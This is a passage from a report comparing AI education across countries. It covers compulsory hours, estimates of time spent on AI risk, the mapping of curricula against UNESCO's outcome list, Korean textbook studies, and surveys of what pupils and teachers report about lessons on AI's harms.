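| Qatar, Computing and Information Technology (High Tech Track) | 600 | 2% | 12 |

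The totals for Serbia and Jordan follow from their hours and percentages. UNESCO gives Qatar's share only as "less than 5 per cent", but 12 hours out of 600 is 2%. Pupils on Qatar's technical track therefore had six times as many hours on ethics and social impact as Serbian pupils, but the share of their total hours was 30 times smaller.

The short courses also spent most of this time on applications. The four shortest curricula gave the category an average of 45% of their time, with about 33 percentage points for applications, 10 for ethics and 1.5 for social implications. If Serbia's course followed that pattern, pupils spent about 20 minutes on the ethics of AI.

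The overall average of 24% has the same problem, since a three-hour course affects it as much as a 600-hour one. If we instead add up the average hours for the three categories, we get 168.5 hours, of which 29.7, or about 18%, went to ethics and social impact.

Austria has two entries in the table because the study gives conflicting figures for it. One passage lists Austria's course among the long curricula that spent less than 10% of their time on ethics and social impact. Another gives 35%, or 50 hours. The higher figure is more credible because it comes with a breakdown of all nine topics that adds up to 100%. About 22 of those 50 hours, though, were for applications of AI in other fields.

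### What has changed since 2021

Only four of the ten school systems compared here were among the 11 countries: South Korea, China, the UAE and India. Their entries are now out of date:

- South Korea reported two high-school electives, and has since added AI to compulsory middle-school informatics.
- China's entry was for its national informatics curriculum. It predates the minimum AI hours in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou.
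- The UAE taught AI within several subjects, and now has an AI subject for every grade.
- India's entry was a set of modules from Atal Tinker Labs, a government innovation programme, and not the elective of its main national school board.

Singapore told UNESCO that it had no AI curriculum. It now has the AI for Fun modules.

No organisation appears to have repeated UNESCO's exercise, and later work still depends on its data. For example, *Literature Review on AI Education Programs and Guidelines from Leading Countries* (2024) ends with an analysis of that data.

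Regular statistics on teaching time don't count the hours spent on AI. The OECD's *How much time do students spend in the classroom?* breaks compulsory time down by subject, with a category for information and communication technologies (ICT) but none for AI. For South Korea's lower secondary schools, it includes ICT in the figure for natural sciences, along with technology and practical skills. In nearly two-thirds of European countries, primary schools teach digital competence across all subjects, often without setting aside separate hours for it.

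### A method for estimating risk hours

Where a subject has official hours and a list of outcomes, a simple formula gives a rough estimate:

risk hours = subject hours × (outcomes about risk ÷ all outcomes)

Suppose a course has 68 lessons and 20 outcomes, and two of the outcomes are about how AI fails or does harm. The estimate is 68 × 2/20, or 6.8 lessons.

The formula assumes that teachers spend equal time on every outcome, which is false. Hong Kong's lesson plan on AI ethics allows a small test because it lists the minutes for each part. Five ethical principles share 32 minutes, so an equal split would give each one 6.4 minutes, but the plan gives transparency 3 minutes and responsibility 10. The formula could easily be wrong by a factor of two for a single topic, though some of these errors should cancel out over many outcomes.

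The formula will probably overestimate the time spent on risk content wherever the other outcomes are mostly practical. An outcome such as "write a program that sorts a list" can take weeks, while a teacher can cover "recognise that AI can be biased" in ten minutes. These errors won't cancel out, because they are all in the same direction.

Counting hours by lesson title can also give too low a figure. Pupils in Hong Kong learn a good deal about errors by training an image classifier badly, but the lesson has a purely technical title, so a coder who read only the titles would miss this content.

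The risk share also depends on how officials divide a curriculum into outcomes. If they split programming into ten outcomes and put everything about ethics into one, the risk share falls, even if teachers spend the same time on each topic as before.

The formula doesn't work for Finland's multiliteracy or Australia's general capabilities, which have no classroom hours of their own. How much time students spend on AI in these areas is unknown, and can't be assumed to be zero.

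### The method applied to South Korea

South Korea's middle schools must teach at least 68 hours of informatics. Asia Business Daily says the curriculum uses class hours for primary and middle schools. A class hour lasts 45 minutes in middle school and 40 in primary school.

The estimate needs a count of the achievement standards that concern AI risk. The closest published substitute is the comparison by 정 and colleagues, who counted broader "knowledge elements" and matched 11 of them in middle-school informatics, one of which was AI. They did not count risk content separately, so its share of the AI lessons has to come from other sources. The UNESCO data give a low value of 12%, for ethics and social implications, and Hong Kong's module gives a high value of 29%.

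1. Subject time: 68 class hours.
2. Time on AI: 68 × 1/11 = 6.2 class hours.
3. Time on AI risk: 6.2 × 12% to 29% = 0.7 to 1.8 class hours.
4. In minutes: about 35 to 80, over three years of middle school.

The second step is the weakest. 정 and colleagues report that AI was one of the areas whose share of the content changed most in the 2022 revision, so it may well take up more than one-eleventh of the subject. Even if the true share were twice as large, pupils would still spend less than three hours on AI risks in three years.

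The formula gives zero for primary practical arts, where 정 and colleagues found no match for AI, even though the subject has a unit on AI.

The estimated number of AI lessons in the high-school elective, Informatics, depends heavily on the method. The course has five areas and usually 64 lessons, so an equal split gives AI almost 13 lessons. In the teachers' guide by 전 and 김, however, AI takes up at most 13% of the pages on the five areas, which would be about eight lessons at most. Page counts are a poor measure of class time, but an equal split isn't obviously better.

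A full count of the achievement standards would make the first two steps more reliable. The assumption of equal time would remain, and only lesson plans or classroom observation could test it.

### Compulsory, optional and unspecified time

In this table, "unspecified" means that official documents expect pupils to learn the material, or encourage schools to teach it, but set no hours. Most entries give the hours for AI as a whole or for the subject that contains it. Only Hong Kong's entry gives separate hours for ethics and society.

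| School system | Compulsory time | Optional or advised time | Unspecified time |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Informatics: 34 class hours in grades 5–6, 68 in middle school | Usually 64 lessons for each high-school elective | Media area of Korean language |
| Singapore | Code for Fun: 10 hours in upper primary | Code for Fun in secondary school: 10 hours; AI for Fun: 5–10 hours a module | Cyber Wellness |
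| Hong Kong | None set | AI module: 12.25 hours, of which 3.5 are on ethics, work and society | 2026 AI literacy framework |
| China | AI lessons a year: at least 8 in Beijing, 10 in Hangzhou, and 6–10 in grades 1–9 in Guangdong | "AI foundation" module in grades 10–12, hours not given | AI unit in the national informatics standards |
| United Arab Emirates | None set | None identified | AI subject, compulsory in government schools |
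| India | None set | Module for classes 6–8: 15 hours; elective in classes 9–12, hours not given | AI teaching planned from class 3 |
| England | None set | GCSE in computer science, hours not given | Computing; relationships and health lessons |
| Finland | None set | Local courses, such as Turku's | Multiliteracy and digital competence |
| Australia | None set nationally | Digital Technologies in Years 9–10, hours not given | Digital Technologies to Year 8; general capabilities |
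| US states | Tennessee: one computer science credit, with no set share for AI | The teachers' association's model: 20–40 hours of computer science a year in primary school | AI in most state standards |

In the table, only the Chinese cities and provinces have a compulsory minimum for AI itself. In grades 7 to 9, Beijing requires at least 24 class hours, all on AI. South Korea requires 68, but these are for a whole subject, and only an estimated six or so are on AI. Beijing's pupils may therefore spend more time on AI, even though a ranking by compulsory hours would put South Korea's middle schools well above Beijing's.

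The last column contains some of the strongest requirements. England's statutory guidance on relationships lessons, which covers false intimacy with chatbots, sets no hours. The Emirati subject has no figure either, but it runs from kindergarten to grade 12, so its total could be one of the largest in the table.

### How much of the school year this takes

The OECD defines compulsory instruction time as the hours that almost every public school must provide and almost every pupil must attend, not including breaks or homework. Across OECD countries in 2024–25, compulsory instruction time averaged 804 hours a year in primary school and 922 in lower secondary school, according to OECD data.

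South Korea's totals are lower, at 655 hours a year in primary school and 842 in lower secondary, according to an OECD country note (2025). (The note gives the OECD lower secondary average as 909 hours instead of 922, a difference too small to matter here.) The OECD has since published *Education at a Glance 2026* (2026), but The Korea Times still gave the 655-hour figure that September in *Would longer school days keep kids out of private academies?* (2026).

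| Teaching | Time | Total teaching time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: informatics, grades 5–6 | 22.7 hours over two years | 1,310 hours | 1.7% |
| South Korea: informatics, middle school | 51 hours over three years | 2,526 hours | 2.0% |
| South Korea: AI risk content in middle-school informatics, as estimated above | 0.6–1.3 hours over three years | 2,526 hours | 0.02–0.05% |
| Median AI curriculum in UNESCO's survey | 21 hours a year | 922 hours, the OECD average for lower secondary | 2.3% |
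| Computer science in the US teachers' association's model, New Jersey primary schools | 20–40 hours a year | 720 hours | 2.8–5.6% |
| The same model, Texas primary schools | 20–40 hours a year | 1,260 hours | 1.6–3.2% |

The Korean rows give class hours converted to 60-minute hours, the unit the OECD uses. Without the conversion, the middle school share would be 2.7%, a third too high. The share for grades 5 and 6 is a slight overestimate because it is based on the primary average of 655 teaching hours, and older primary pupils have longer school weeks than younger ones.

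The two American rows are New Jersey, which has the lowest estimated minimum teaching time of any US state, and Texas, which has the highest. The same lessons would take up nearly twice as large a share of the year in New Jersey as in Texas, so a New Jersey school would have to give up more of its other teaching to fit them in.

For some countries, we can't calculate the share of classroom time spent on AI. England requires enough time for a broad and balanced curriculum but doesn't prescribe a number of teaching hours, so we have neither a total nor a figure for AI. Australia has the most compulsory time in the OECD, at 11,000 hours over 11 years, but no national figure for AI. An Australian school could teach ten hours of AI a year and use only 1% of that time.

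All these totals are official hours, and the OECD warns that cancelled lessons and absent teachers can leave pupils with fewer. Lost lessons matter more in a subject with few hours. A Korean primary school that spreads its 34 class hours of informatics evenly over grades 5 and 6 teaches 17 a year, so missing one removes about 6% of the year's informatics teaching. If the missed lesson was the one on AI's faults, pupils might not return to the topic until middle school.

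## Studies that check curricula and textbooks for AI risk content

The estimates of classroom time above require a count of the learning outcomes that concern risk. Curriculum mapping can produce that count by checking curricula against a fixed list of outcomes. UNESCO's 2022 study provides such a list, with 222 outcomes from existing AI curricula. *Mapping Upper Secondary Computer Science Specifications Against UNESCO’s Framework* (Mahon, Mac Namee and Becker, 2024) applied it to computing courses for pupils aged 16 to 18 in Ireland, England, Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland, Malta and Western Australia.

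### How the mapping worked

1. UNESCO extracted learning outcomes from the curricula in its study and sorted them into 110 on knowledge, 80 on skills, and 32 on values and attitudes.
2. Mahon and colleagues numbered the outcomes and chose the documents to check. England has several exam boards, and they used the AS and A-level specifications of one, OCR.
3. One author rated every outcome for each system on a four-point scale: not addressed, partially addressed, interwoven into content, or addressed in content.
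4. Another author reviewed the ratings, and all three authors settled disagreements by discussion.
5. They published tables with a cross for each system that did not address an outcome at all.

All seven systems got a cross for the outcome "Identifies deepfakes". A specification that required pupils to do this would get the top rating, and one that only required them to judge whether digital content is reliable might count as partial coverage.

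The published tables don't distinguish the three higher ratings, so the crosses are more informative than the blanks.

The courses also enrol few students. In 2023, 659 students sat the computer science A-level in Wales and 596 took the equivalent course in Northern Ireland, so even a perfect score for a course would be weak evidence of what most 17-year-olds learn.

### What the seven courses leave out

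Mahon and colleagues found that all seven systems under-represented values and attitudes, particularly "social" and "societal" ones such as integrity and responsibility. Counting the crosses confirms that these two groups are covered less than the other values, but the gaps in knowledge and skills are much larger.

| Part of UNESCO's list | Outcomes in the tables | Share of ratings that are "not addressed" |
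|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: understanding, using and developing AI | 32 | 72% |
| Knowledge: ethics and social impact | 45 | 57% |
| Skills: understanding, using and developing AI | 23 | 83% |
| Skills: ethics and social impact | 17 | 85% |
| Values: social and societal | 12 | 29% |
| Values: personal and human | 19 | 7% |

The courses are more likely to expect pupils to know about an ethical problem than to do anything with that knowledge. Thirteen of the 17 skills in ethics and social impact are missing from all seven systems. Besides identifying deepfakes, they include:

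- identifying bias in AI algorithms
- finding bias in a table of messy data
- standing up for yourself and seeking redress, for example when someone violates your rights
- avoiding threats to physical and mental well-being from information technology.

Among the knowledge outcomes, none of the seven addresses the social consequences of deepfakes or has pupils analyse cases where AI has been clearly fair or unfair. Six don't address algorithmic bias and its sources. Four don't address AI's limitations, but only one leaves out how AI can benefit people.

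These courses contain little AI content of any kind, and five of the seven don't address what AI is. They cover knowledge about ethics and social impact better than knowledge of how AI works. Northern Ireland's course, Digital Technology, addresses more of the knowledge outcomes than the others do, although its specification dates from 2019.

Some of the gaps also reflect pupils' ages. UNESCO's list covers kindergarten to the end of secondary school, but Mahon and colleagues applied all of it to courses for the last two years. All seven courses lack block-based programming, in which children snap together ready-made commands, but few people would expect a course for 17-year-olds to include it. Pupils may also have learned about misinformation at 13 in another subject.

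The ratings describe documents that were current in 2024, and there is little evidence that any of the seven has changed since. England's 2026 draft stops at age 16, so it doesn't change the A-level. Ireland's curriculum council, the NCCA, has drafted a computer science specification for consultation. It has the same three strands as the one Mahon and colleagues rated, and while it is a draft it doesn't change what schools teach. Scotland was due to replace its qualifications body in 2025, which could lead to new courses but doesn't itself change any.

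### How far to trust the ratings

Mahon and colleagues report no figure for agreement between coders, and their procedure couldn't have produced a meaningful one. The second author saw the first author's ratings before judging them, and people tend to accept a plausible rating when shown one. Memon and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of US state guidance by having two people code each document independently.

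UNESCO's list allows a rough check of whether the ratings are consistent, because it repeats some outcomes word for word, once as knowledge or a skill and again as an example of a value. A repeated outcome should get the same number of crosses both times.

| Outcome | Systems that lack it as knowledge or a skill | Systems that lack it as a value |
|---|---|---|
| Understands methods of reducing bias in AI algorithms | 6 | 0 |
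| Explains how programmers' biases influence the fairness of AI rules | 5 | 0 |
| Researches exposed private data on the internet | 7 | 0 |
| Understands that humans control AI and machine learning | 4 | 0 |
| Writes guidance for AI developers on making AI ethically | 7 | 6 |

UNESCO presents the sentences in its values table only as examples, so a rater may have asked whether a course promotes integrity in general, a much easier test to meet than a sentence about reducing bias. That would explain why the values tables have so few crosses. Whatever the reason, a blank in these tables is poor evidence that a course covers the outcome, and the knowledge and skills tables are a better guide to risk content.

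### Risks that the list itself omits

The outcome "Understands that humans control AI and machine learning" in the table above is a problem for a different reason, because it states as fact what the sixth risk type, loss of human control, treats as uncertain. UNESCO lists it under both "human agency" and "personal responsibility", so the intended lesson is probably that people must answer for what their machines do. That is a good lesson, and the statement is true enough of a program that sorts photographs, but as a general claim about AI it teaches pupils that the question is settled.

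It also distorts the scoring, because a course that taught pupils that people will always control AI would fully meet the outcome, while one in which pupils considered whether people could lose control, and what would follow, might be marked as not meeting it.

One outcome on the list, "Understands the concepts and challenges of artificial general intelligence", could lead to the subject. Six of the seven systems don't address this outcome. A course could also address it without covering the subject, because "challenges" could mean the difficulty of building such a system.

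The next table matches each risk type with the closest outcomes in UNESCO's list. It gives examples, not a full count, because many outcomes fit more than one type.

| Risk type | Closest outcome or outcomes | Systems that lack it, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and limits | Describes the limitations of AI | 4 |
| Bias and privacy | Identifies instances of bias in AI algorithms | 7 |
| Bias and privacy | Protects personal data and privacy (skill) | 1 |
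| Misuse such as deepfakes and fraud | Identifies deepfakes | 7 |
| Misuse such as deepfakes and fraud | Understands how misinformation spreads | 5 |
| Effects on the user | Avoids health risks and threats to well-being related to IT | 7 |
| Effects on society | Understands how AI is changing jobs | 0 |
| Effects on society | Knows the computational and environmental costs of generating AI | 4 |
| Loss of human control and mass-casualty misuse | Understands the challenges of artificial general intelligence | 6 |

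UNESCO's list predates ChatGPT and has no outcome on chatbots inventing facts or on people becoming dependent on them. It does mention fake homework as a possible use of GANs, an older technology for generating images and text. UNESCO's introduction notes that armed forces have used AI to identify bombing targets, but no outcome covers weapons.

A mapping can only score the risks on its list. If all seven specifications had required a lesson on AI systems that resist being switched off, the 222 ratings would have been almost the same. A careful reader might have noticed the lesson and mentioned it in the text, but coders would record it reliably only if the method had an open category for risks without their own row.

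UNESCO built its list by reading curricula and writing down what they contained. It warns that the list describes current practice, not what schools should teach. A cross therefore means that a course lacks something that at least one other curriculum included. Sometimes only one did, as with the outcome on the "six key features of misinformation", which comes from an MIT course. Mahon and colleagues also say that they avoid judging the curricula, but they then conclude that the gaps show a need for updates. They may well be right about deepfakes and bias, but that conclusion needs an argument about what pupils ought to know, not just a list of what other curricula contain.

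### Comparisons published since 2024

Mahon's doctoral thesis, *Reimagining Post-Primary Computer Science Education in Ireland* (2025), builds on the mapping with a literature review and research on Irish teachers. It concludes that AI, including generative AI, remains underdeveloped in Ireland's formal curriculum.

Other comparisons cover more countries but do less coding of documents. *Developing K-12 AI Literacy in Different Countries* (Grover, Ravindran and colleagues, 2025) has specialists from India, Hong Kong, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and the United States each describe one education system. They didn't check documents against a shared list, so a risk missing from one account may still be in that system's curriculum.

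An advantage of the format is that contributors could raise risks missing from UNESCO's list. Kong, writing on Hong Kong, worries mainly that pupils who get finished answers from chatbots will lose the habit of asking questions and thinking problems through. Ravindran describes AI Samarth, an Indian programme for pupils, parents and teachers, whose learning outcomes include using judgement to avoid over-reliance on AI. Both concern effects on the user, which the UNESCO list barely covers beyond health and well-being. Wong, writing on Singapore, mentions a free online course for ages 16 to 19 on algorithmic bias, privacy and responsibility. For teenagers who choose to take it, the course could fill part of the gap left by the Cyber Wellness lessons.

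UNESCO has also published a newer framework of AI competences for pupils. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Exploring how well Experience AI maps to UNESCO’s AI competency framework* compares it with lessons the foundation developed with Google DeepMind. The foundation compared every lesson objective with every goal in the framework and found that they don't match one to one, so counting objectives could give a different result from counting goals. The foundation was assessing its own product, but it has published the full mapping, so others can check it.

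Curriculum bodies are doing similar work. CIDREE (2024), a network of European education institutes, describes an audit of AI in education across its members. Ireland's NCCA leads the audit, which is part of a project planned to last several years. Such an audit could draw on officials' knowledge of their own documents, but officials may also overstate what the documents cover.

There is more research on teaching AI ethics than on what curricula require. *Fostering responsible AI literacy* (2025) reviews 68 peer-reviewed publications from January 2014 to March 2025 and concludes that classrooms still give AI ethics too low a priority. Because it reviews research papers, it can't show which countries require the subject. None of the comparisons in this section counts learning outcomes by type of risk.

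### Textbooks and ethics courses in South Korea

Textbooks are closer to the classroom than a curriculum is, and South Korea has a growing literature on them. 최문석, 최현재 and colleagues (2025), in *2022 개정 교육과정에 따른 초등학교 정보교육 관련 교과서 분석 연구*, examined the AI content of nine primary practical arts textbooks. They checked the books against the achievement standards and then applied Romey's analysis, an established way to measure how far a textbook makes pupils think. For the running text, its basic index is:

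index = sentences that ask pupils to work something out ÷ sentences that supply facts, definitions or conclusions

The statement "AI can be biased when its data is unbalanced" would count in the denominator, while the question "Why does this model recognise some faces less well than others?" would count in the numerator. A book that only gives pupils information therefore scores zero, however many risks it names.

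최 and colleagues found that all nine books generally followed the achievement standards faithfully. The pictures, diagrams and activities tended to be exploratory, unlike the text. This is fairly encouraging for risk content, because activities can let pupils make a model fail and find out why. But the index measures how a book teaches, so it can't be used to count content by risk type. A lively activity on sorting pictures of fruit raises it as much as one on biased data.

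Other researchers analyse textbooks by computer, often with a measure called TF-IDF, which looks for words that are distinctive of one book:

score = times the word appears in the book × log(number of books ÷ number of books that contain the word)

If "bias" appears in all nine books, the fraction is 9 ÷ 9 and its logarithm is zero, so "bias" scores zero in every book, even if each has a whole chapter on it. The measure is useful for finding what makes one textbook different, but it can hide a risk that all of them cover. A plain word count avoids this problem, but it counts a warning about bias the same way as a definition of it.

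Some Korean teaching on AI ethics comes from regional education offices rather than the national curriculum. *Analysis of the Status of AI Ethics Education in Elementary Schools* (2025) compares the primary school materials of the Seoul and Gyeonggi offices and reports that Seoul has developed its own model and content for AI ethics. In February 2025, Gyeonggi announced a middle-school subject called "Wise AI Ethical Life" with its own textbook, according to Asia Business Daily's *Gyeonggi Office of Education Strengthens AI Ethics Education for Students*. A study limited to the national standards would therefore underestimate what some pupils in these two regions can learn.

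*인공지능과 2022 개정 도덕과 교육과정* (권수현, 2024) is the most relevant Korean study on loss of human control over AI. It examines Exploring Ethical Issues, a high-school moral education elective in the 2022 curriculum. The course covers AI at length but leaves out superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intellectual ability) and the "posthumans" who might follow. 권수현 asks whether people could cope with AI that sets its own goals and redesigns itself, and argues that the course should prepare pupils for that possibility.

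This is one scholar's reading of one elective, without systematic coding of the text or a second reader. Adding superintelligence to the course also wouldn't guarantee a lesson on loss of control. 권수현 expects further technical progress to solve the problems that technical progress creates, and a teacher who shared that view could cover superintelligence without asking what happens if people can't correct it. Still, a coder who recorded only that the course includes plenty of AI ethics would have missed that it leaves out superintelligence.

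None of these studies covers Chinese textbooks. The phrase "ethical and safety challenges" in China's 2022 standards is broad, so the textbooks could be more specific, but we can't tell from the standards alone whether they are.

### Whether broad wording should count

Critics could object that any study that looks for named risks penalises flexible curricula, and that a long list of such risks mainly reflects when a curriculum was written. Ireland's *Computer Science Curriculum Specification*, published on Curriculum Online, includes "how computing technology impacts the world around us" in the subject. Like Finland's shared competences, that line allows teachers to cover deepfakes, chatbot errors or loss of control, but a search for those terms would miss it.

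Mahon and colleagues' scale partly meets the objection, since it gives credit for partial and interwoven coverage. All seven systems got at least some credit for covering how AI is changing jobs, although five of them don't address what AI is. The most likely explanation is that the raters accepted broad statements in the specifications about computers and employment. None of the seven got any credit for the consequences of deepfakes, which would fit just as well under the effects of technology on society. The raters seem to have accepted broad wording as coverage of a harm that computing teachers have discussed for decades, but not of a newer one.

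However, teachers can easily skip a risk that nobody has named. The Korean textbooks give this some support. If publishers follow the achievement standards faithfully, a harm missing from the standards is less likely to reach the textbook, and a teacher who relies on the book may never think of it. A teacher with two years to prepare a class for an A-level also has little reason to spend a lesson on something the specification doesn't mention. Gyeonggi's decision to create a separate ethics subject suggests that officials there didn't want to rely on teachers to fit ethics into other subjects.

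Researchers can record the risks a curriculum names separately from those it permits, because the first better shows what pupils are likely to be taught and the second what a school may teach. The Irish line would then count as permitting all six risk types and naming none, while Ohio's outcome on unbalanced training sets would count as naming one. Adding the two counts into one score would make the Irish line appear to cover AI risk better than Ohio's outcome.

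## What teachers and pupils report about lessons

Several American surveys from 2025 and 2026 asked pupils or teachers whether schools had covered AI's errors and harms. The evidence for England and South Korea is thinner and comes from focus groups, figures on teacher training and individual teachers' accounts.

### Lessons on risk and rules about schoolwork

*Hand in Hand*, a report on the 2024–25 school year by the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, has the most useful figures because it covers AI's risks separately from school rules. The organisation surveyed 1,030 pupils in grades 9 to 12 and 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12, according to its press release, *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools*. For Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 ticked the topics that a teacher had "ever discussed in class".

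| Topic | Kind of content | Center for Democracy & Technology, 2025 | Common Sense Media, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General risks, such as biased or inaccurate output | Risk | 17% | Not asked |
| What to do when an AI tool goes wrong | Risk | 14% | Not asked |
| How to tell whether AI information is accurate | Risk | Not asked | 26% |
| How to use AI safely | Risk, loosely | Not asked | 30% |
| What AI is and how it works | Background | 12% | 27% |
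| When pupils may use AI for schoolwork | Rules | 22% | 44% |
| Punishment for breaking the rules | Rules | 17% | Not asked |

In both surveys, more pupils remembered hearing when they could use AI for schoolwork than remembered any other topic. The 2026 figures are higher, but they don't show that teaching improved, because one survey asked about information from the school and the other asked about anything a teacher had ever discussed, even in a single remark.

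Common Sense Media's headline finding is that 73% of teens are missing out on "key AI literacy conversations". That is the share who didn't tick "What AI is and how it works", but some of them may have had a lesson on checking a chatbot's answers. The sample included 335 teens from a non-random online panel, though the pollsters adjusted for this. The margin of error, 4.3 points, is too large to rank the topics between 26% and 30%, but rules clearly came first.

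The questions cover only some of the six risk types. Government Technology said the Center's result was about bias, misinformation or overreliance, but the survey item gave only bias and accuracy as examples. Neither list of topics includes jobs, energy use or loss of human control, so we can't tell from these answers whether any pupils had lessons on those topics.

When the Center for Democracy & Technology asked pupils separately about sexual deepfakes, 40% said their school had given them some discussion or guidance. Pupils were slightly more likely to have heard how the school would punish someone for sharing such an image (15%) than how it harms the person shown (12%). Only 11% had been told whom to report it to.

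Two of the three topics pupils most wanted their schools to cover were AI's general risks and what to do when a tool goes wrong. Teachers most wanted training on using AI effectively, detecting AI-written work and responding to pupils who break the rules, none of which is about AI's risks.

### Why educators report more teaching than pupils do

Educators give a much more favourable account. In *Are AI Literacy Lessons Now the Norm?*, Langreo (2026) reports a survey of 499 American teachers, principals and district leaders, conducted in December 2025 and January 2026. Nearly eight in ten said high-school pupils in their district were getting lessons on what AI is and how to use it responsibly. The figure was 73% for grades 6 to 8, nearly four in ten for grades 4 and 5, and 8% for younger children.

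Four months later, only 27% of the teens in the Common Sense Media survey said a teacher had discussed what AI is or how it works. Langreo and Baker (2026), in *How Teens Are Using AI*, note that the findings "differ somewhat", but the gap is large. Both findings could still be accurate. If one of a district's ten high schools runs an AI course, every educator in the district can truthfully say that high-school pupils there are getting lessons, even though nine-tenths of the pupils have had none. Pupils also forget lessons, and some educators may not know what their colleagues teach.

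The pupils' answers are the better guide to how many pupils learn about AI risks. The educators' answers are more useful for seeing where schools have begun teaching this, and to pupils of what age.

The research organisation RAND found a similar gap in 2025. By that spring, 35% of district leaders said their schools trained pupils to use AI, and more than 80% of pupils said their teachers had not explicitly taught them how to use it for schoolwork, according to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* (2026). These questions were about using AI, and a pupil could answer yes after a lesson on writing better prompts, so the results offer little evidence about lessons on risk.

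Lessons that do take place may also spend little time on harm. Benjamin Riley, who runs a think tank that explains how generative AI works, told Education Week that AI literacy efforts often cover the downsides only superficially. His complaint is plausible, but none of the surveys measured how lessons divide their time. Riley also thinks a truly AI-literate pupil would see that using AI for schoolwork defeats the purpose of school. That view is contested, and teachers could cover the downsides fairly without adopting it.

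Pupils can also know about a risk that no teacher has covered. In RAND's 2025 data, 55% of high-school pupils and 48% of middle-school pupils thought that more use of AI could harm students' critical thinking, compared with 22% of district leaders, who decide whether to pay for lessons. By December 2025, more pupils shared this concern, and the share of pupils and college students using AI for homework had risen from 48% in May to 62%, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026).

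### How many American pupils take computer science

The national enrolment rate is 6.1%, but rates vary widely between states. Stanford HAI gives figures for 42 states. The table includes all six states whose standards have significant AI content, and five others for comparison.

| State | Significant AI content in standards | High schools offering basic computer science | Pupils taking it in 2024–25 | Most who could take it once in four years |
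|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Yes, in an elective | 100% | 25.1% | 100% |
| North Dakota | Yes | 53% | 7% or 16.1% | 28% or 64% |
| Virginia | Yes | 68% | 5% | 20% |
| Ohio | Yes | 61% | 3% | 12% |
| Florida | Yes | 38% | 2% | 8% |
| Colorado | Yes | 66% | Not reported | Unknown |
| South Carolina | No | 92% | 25.7% | 100% |
| Maryland | No | 100% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Tennessee | No | 83% | 13.2% | 53% |
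| Idaho | No | 44% | 1.8% | 7% |
| Minnesota | No | 34% | 1.8% | 7% |

The last column is a rough estimate of the share of pupils who take computer science at some point in high school. It multiplies the share enrolled each year by four, because American high school lasts four years, and caps the result at 100%. If every pupil took the subject for one year, about 25% would be enrolled at any time. Arkansas and South Carolina, which both require it for graduation, are almost exactly at that level. The true figures are lower wherever some pupils take the subject more than once.

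By the same calculation, at most about 24% of pupils nationally take computer science at some point in high school.

Ohio, Florida and Virginia have good standards on AI, but few high-school pupils there are taught them through this subject. The calculation leaves out younger pupils, though, and much of Ohio's AI strand is for kindergarten to grade 8. North Dakota's position is unclear because Stanford HAI reports 16.1% in its text and 7% on its map.

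Access is uneven within states too. In 2025, 91% of large high schools offered computer science, compared with 44% of small ones. Girls, Hispanic pupils and pupils from poorer families are underrepresented among those who take it. If AI risk content stays in computer science, these groups will be the most likely to miss it.

### Time and teachers in England and South Korea

England sets no hours for computing, so each school decides how much time to give it. *South Korea eyes AI future, but classrooms struggle* (Moon, 2025) gives a total of 374 hours for Britain, citing unnamed international data. Over 11 years of compulsory schooling, that is exactly 34 hours a year, or an hour a week for 34 weeks. Such a round result suggests that the total was probably calculated from a model timetable, not from lessons that schools recorded. It is best treated as what a pupil might get in a school that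 teaches computing every year. Many pupils drop the subject at 14, and only about one in nine takes the computer science GCSE.

South Korea sets minimum hours but has difficulty finding teachers. Its nine university departments of computer education admit 193 students a year in total. Training programmes at other universities bring the yearly intake to 434, according to Ministry of Education data that a lawmaker obtained. That is 11 more than in 2021, although the Ministry has roughly doubled informatics hours since then. Some of these trainees will never become teachers.

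Moon reports that many schools assign AI lessons to teachers of other subjects or share one computing teacher among as many as ten schools. A teacher who divides a five-day week equally among ten schools has half a day in each, which is time for three or four lessons. That could be enough for a very small rural school. But a middle school that teaches its 68 hours in one year needs two lessons a week for every class in that grade, or 12 lessons for six classes. The shared teacher could cover at most a third of those.

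A visiting teacher is also poorly placed to teach some of this content. They can show a class how a model fails in one well-prepared lesson, but it takes someone who is in the school every day to notice that a pupil has become attached to a chatbot.

A high-school teacher in Seoul complained in 2025 that the textbooks covered data analysis and regression but not generative AI. Pupils asked why they weren't learning about ChatGPT, and teachers had to write their own materials. This is one teacher's account, and most high-school grades still followed the 2015 curriculum that year, so newer textbooks may be better. An informatics specialist can fill such a gap, but a teacher brought in from another subject will probably teach only what the textbook covers.

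### What the 2026 focus groups in England asked for

In spring 2026, the Raspberry Pi Foundation and the University of Cambridge held student focus groups and teacher workshops in Manchester, London and Cambridge. The students included 14- to 18-year-olds taking computer science at GCSE or A level, and others who had dropped the subject. Eighteen computing teachers from secondary schools across England took part in the workshops.

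One student in London wanted to understand how AI works, "not just be told not to use it". This fits the American surveys, in which pupils had heard more about rules than any other topic. Another student could write some code but didn't know how to use Excel properly, and expected to need Excel more.

The teachers wanted lessons on how AI systems work to cover their ethical implications, not only their technical faults. They also wanted to keep programming, algorithms and networks, which already take up the subject's teaching time. In its six priorities, the foundation tries to meet both demands by cutting outdated or overly specific content. The priorities include AI literacy for every pupil and sustained spending on teacher recruitment and training. The strongest agreement was that a new curriculum will work only if the government also invests in teaching.

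These discussion groups are good evidence of what some well-informed people find wrong with the subject, but they can't show how common any view is. The participants were not a random sample, and the foundation's announcement does not say how many students took part. People in a group discussion also influence one another. The foundation, which promotes computing education and makes its own AI lessons, chose which remarks to publish.

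The selection of teachers matters most for the question of who should teach AI risks. All 18 taught computing, so they could say what computing lessons need, but none of them could make the case for teaching AI risks in citizenship or religious education.

### Training and confidence

In a survey of 1,019 American educators, 83% were confident that they were prepared to teach AI literacy, but only 24% saw it as a formal expectation of their role. That share was higher in middle schools, at 37%. Morning Consult ran the survey, *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), and the technology company IBM paid for it.

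Teachers seem more confident than their training warrants. In the Center's 2025 survey, 22% of teachers had received training that covered AI's general risks, and 14% had learned what to do when a tool gives wrong or biased results. Only 11% had learned how to respond if AI seemed to be damaging a pupil's well-being. Training may have improved since then, but Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) found that only 44% of the 545 teachers surveyed worked in schools that offered any AI training.

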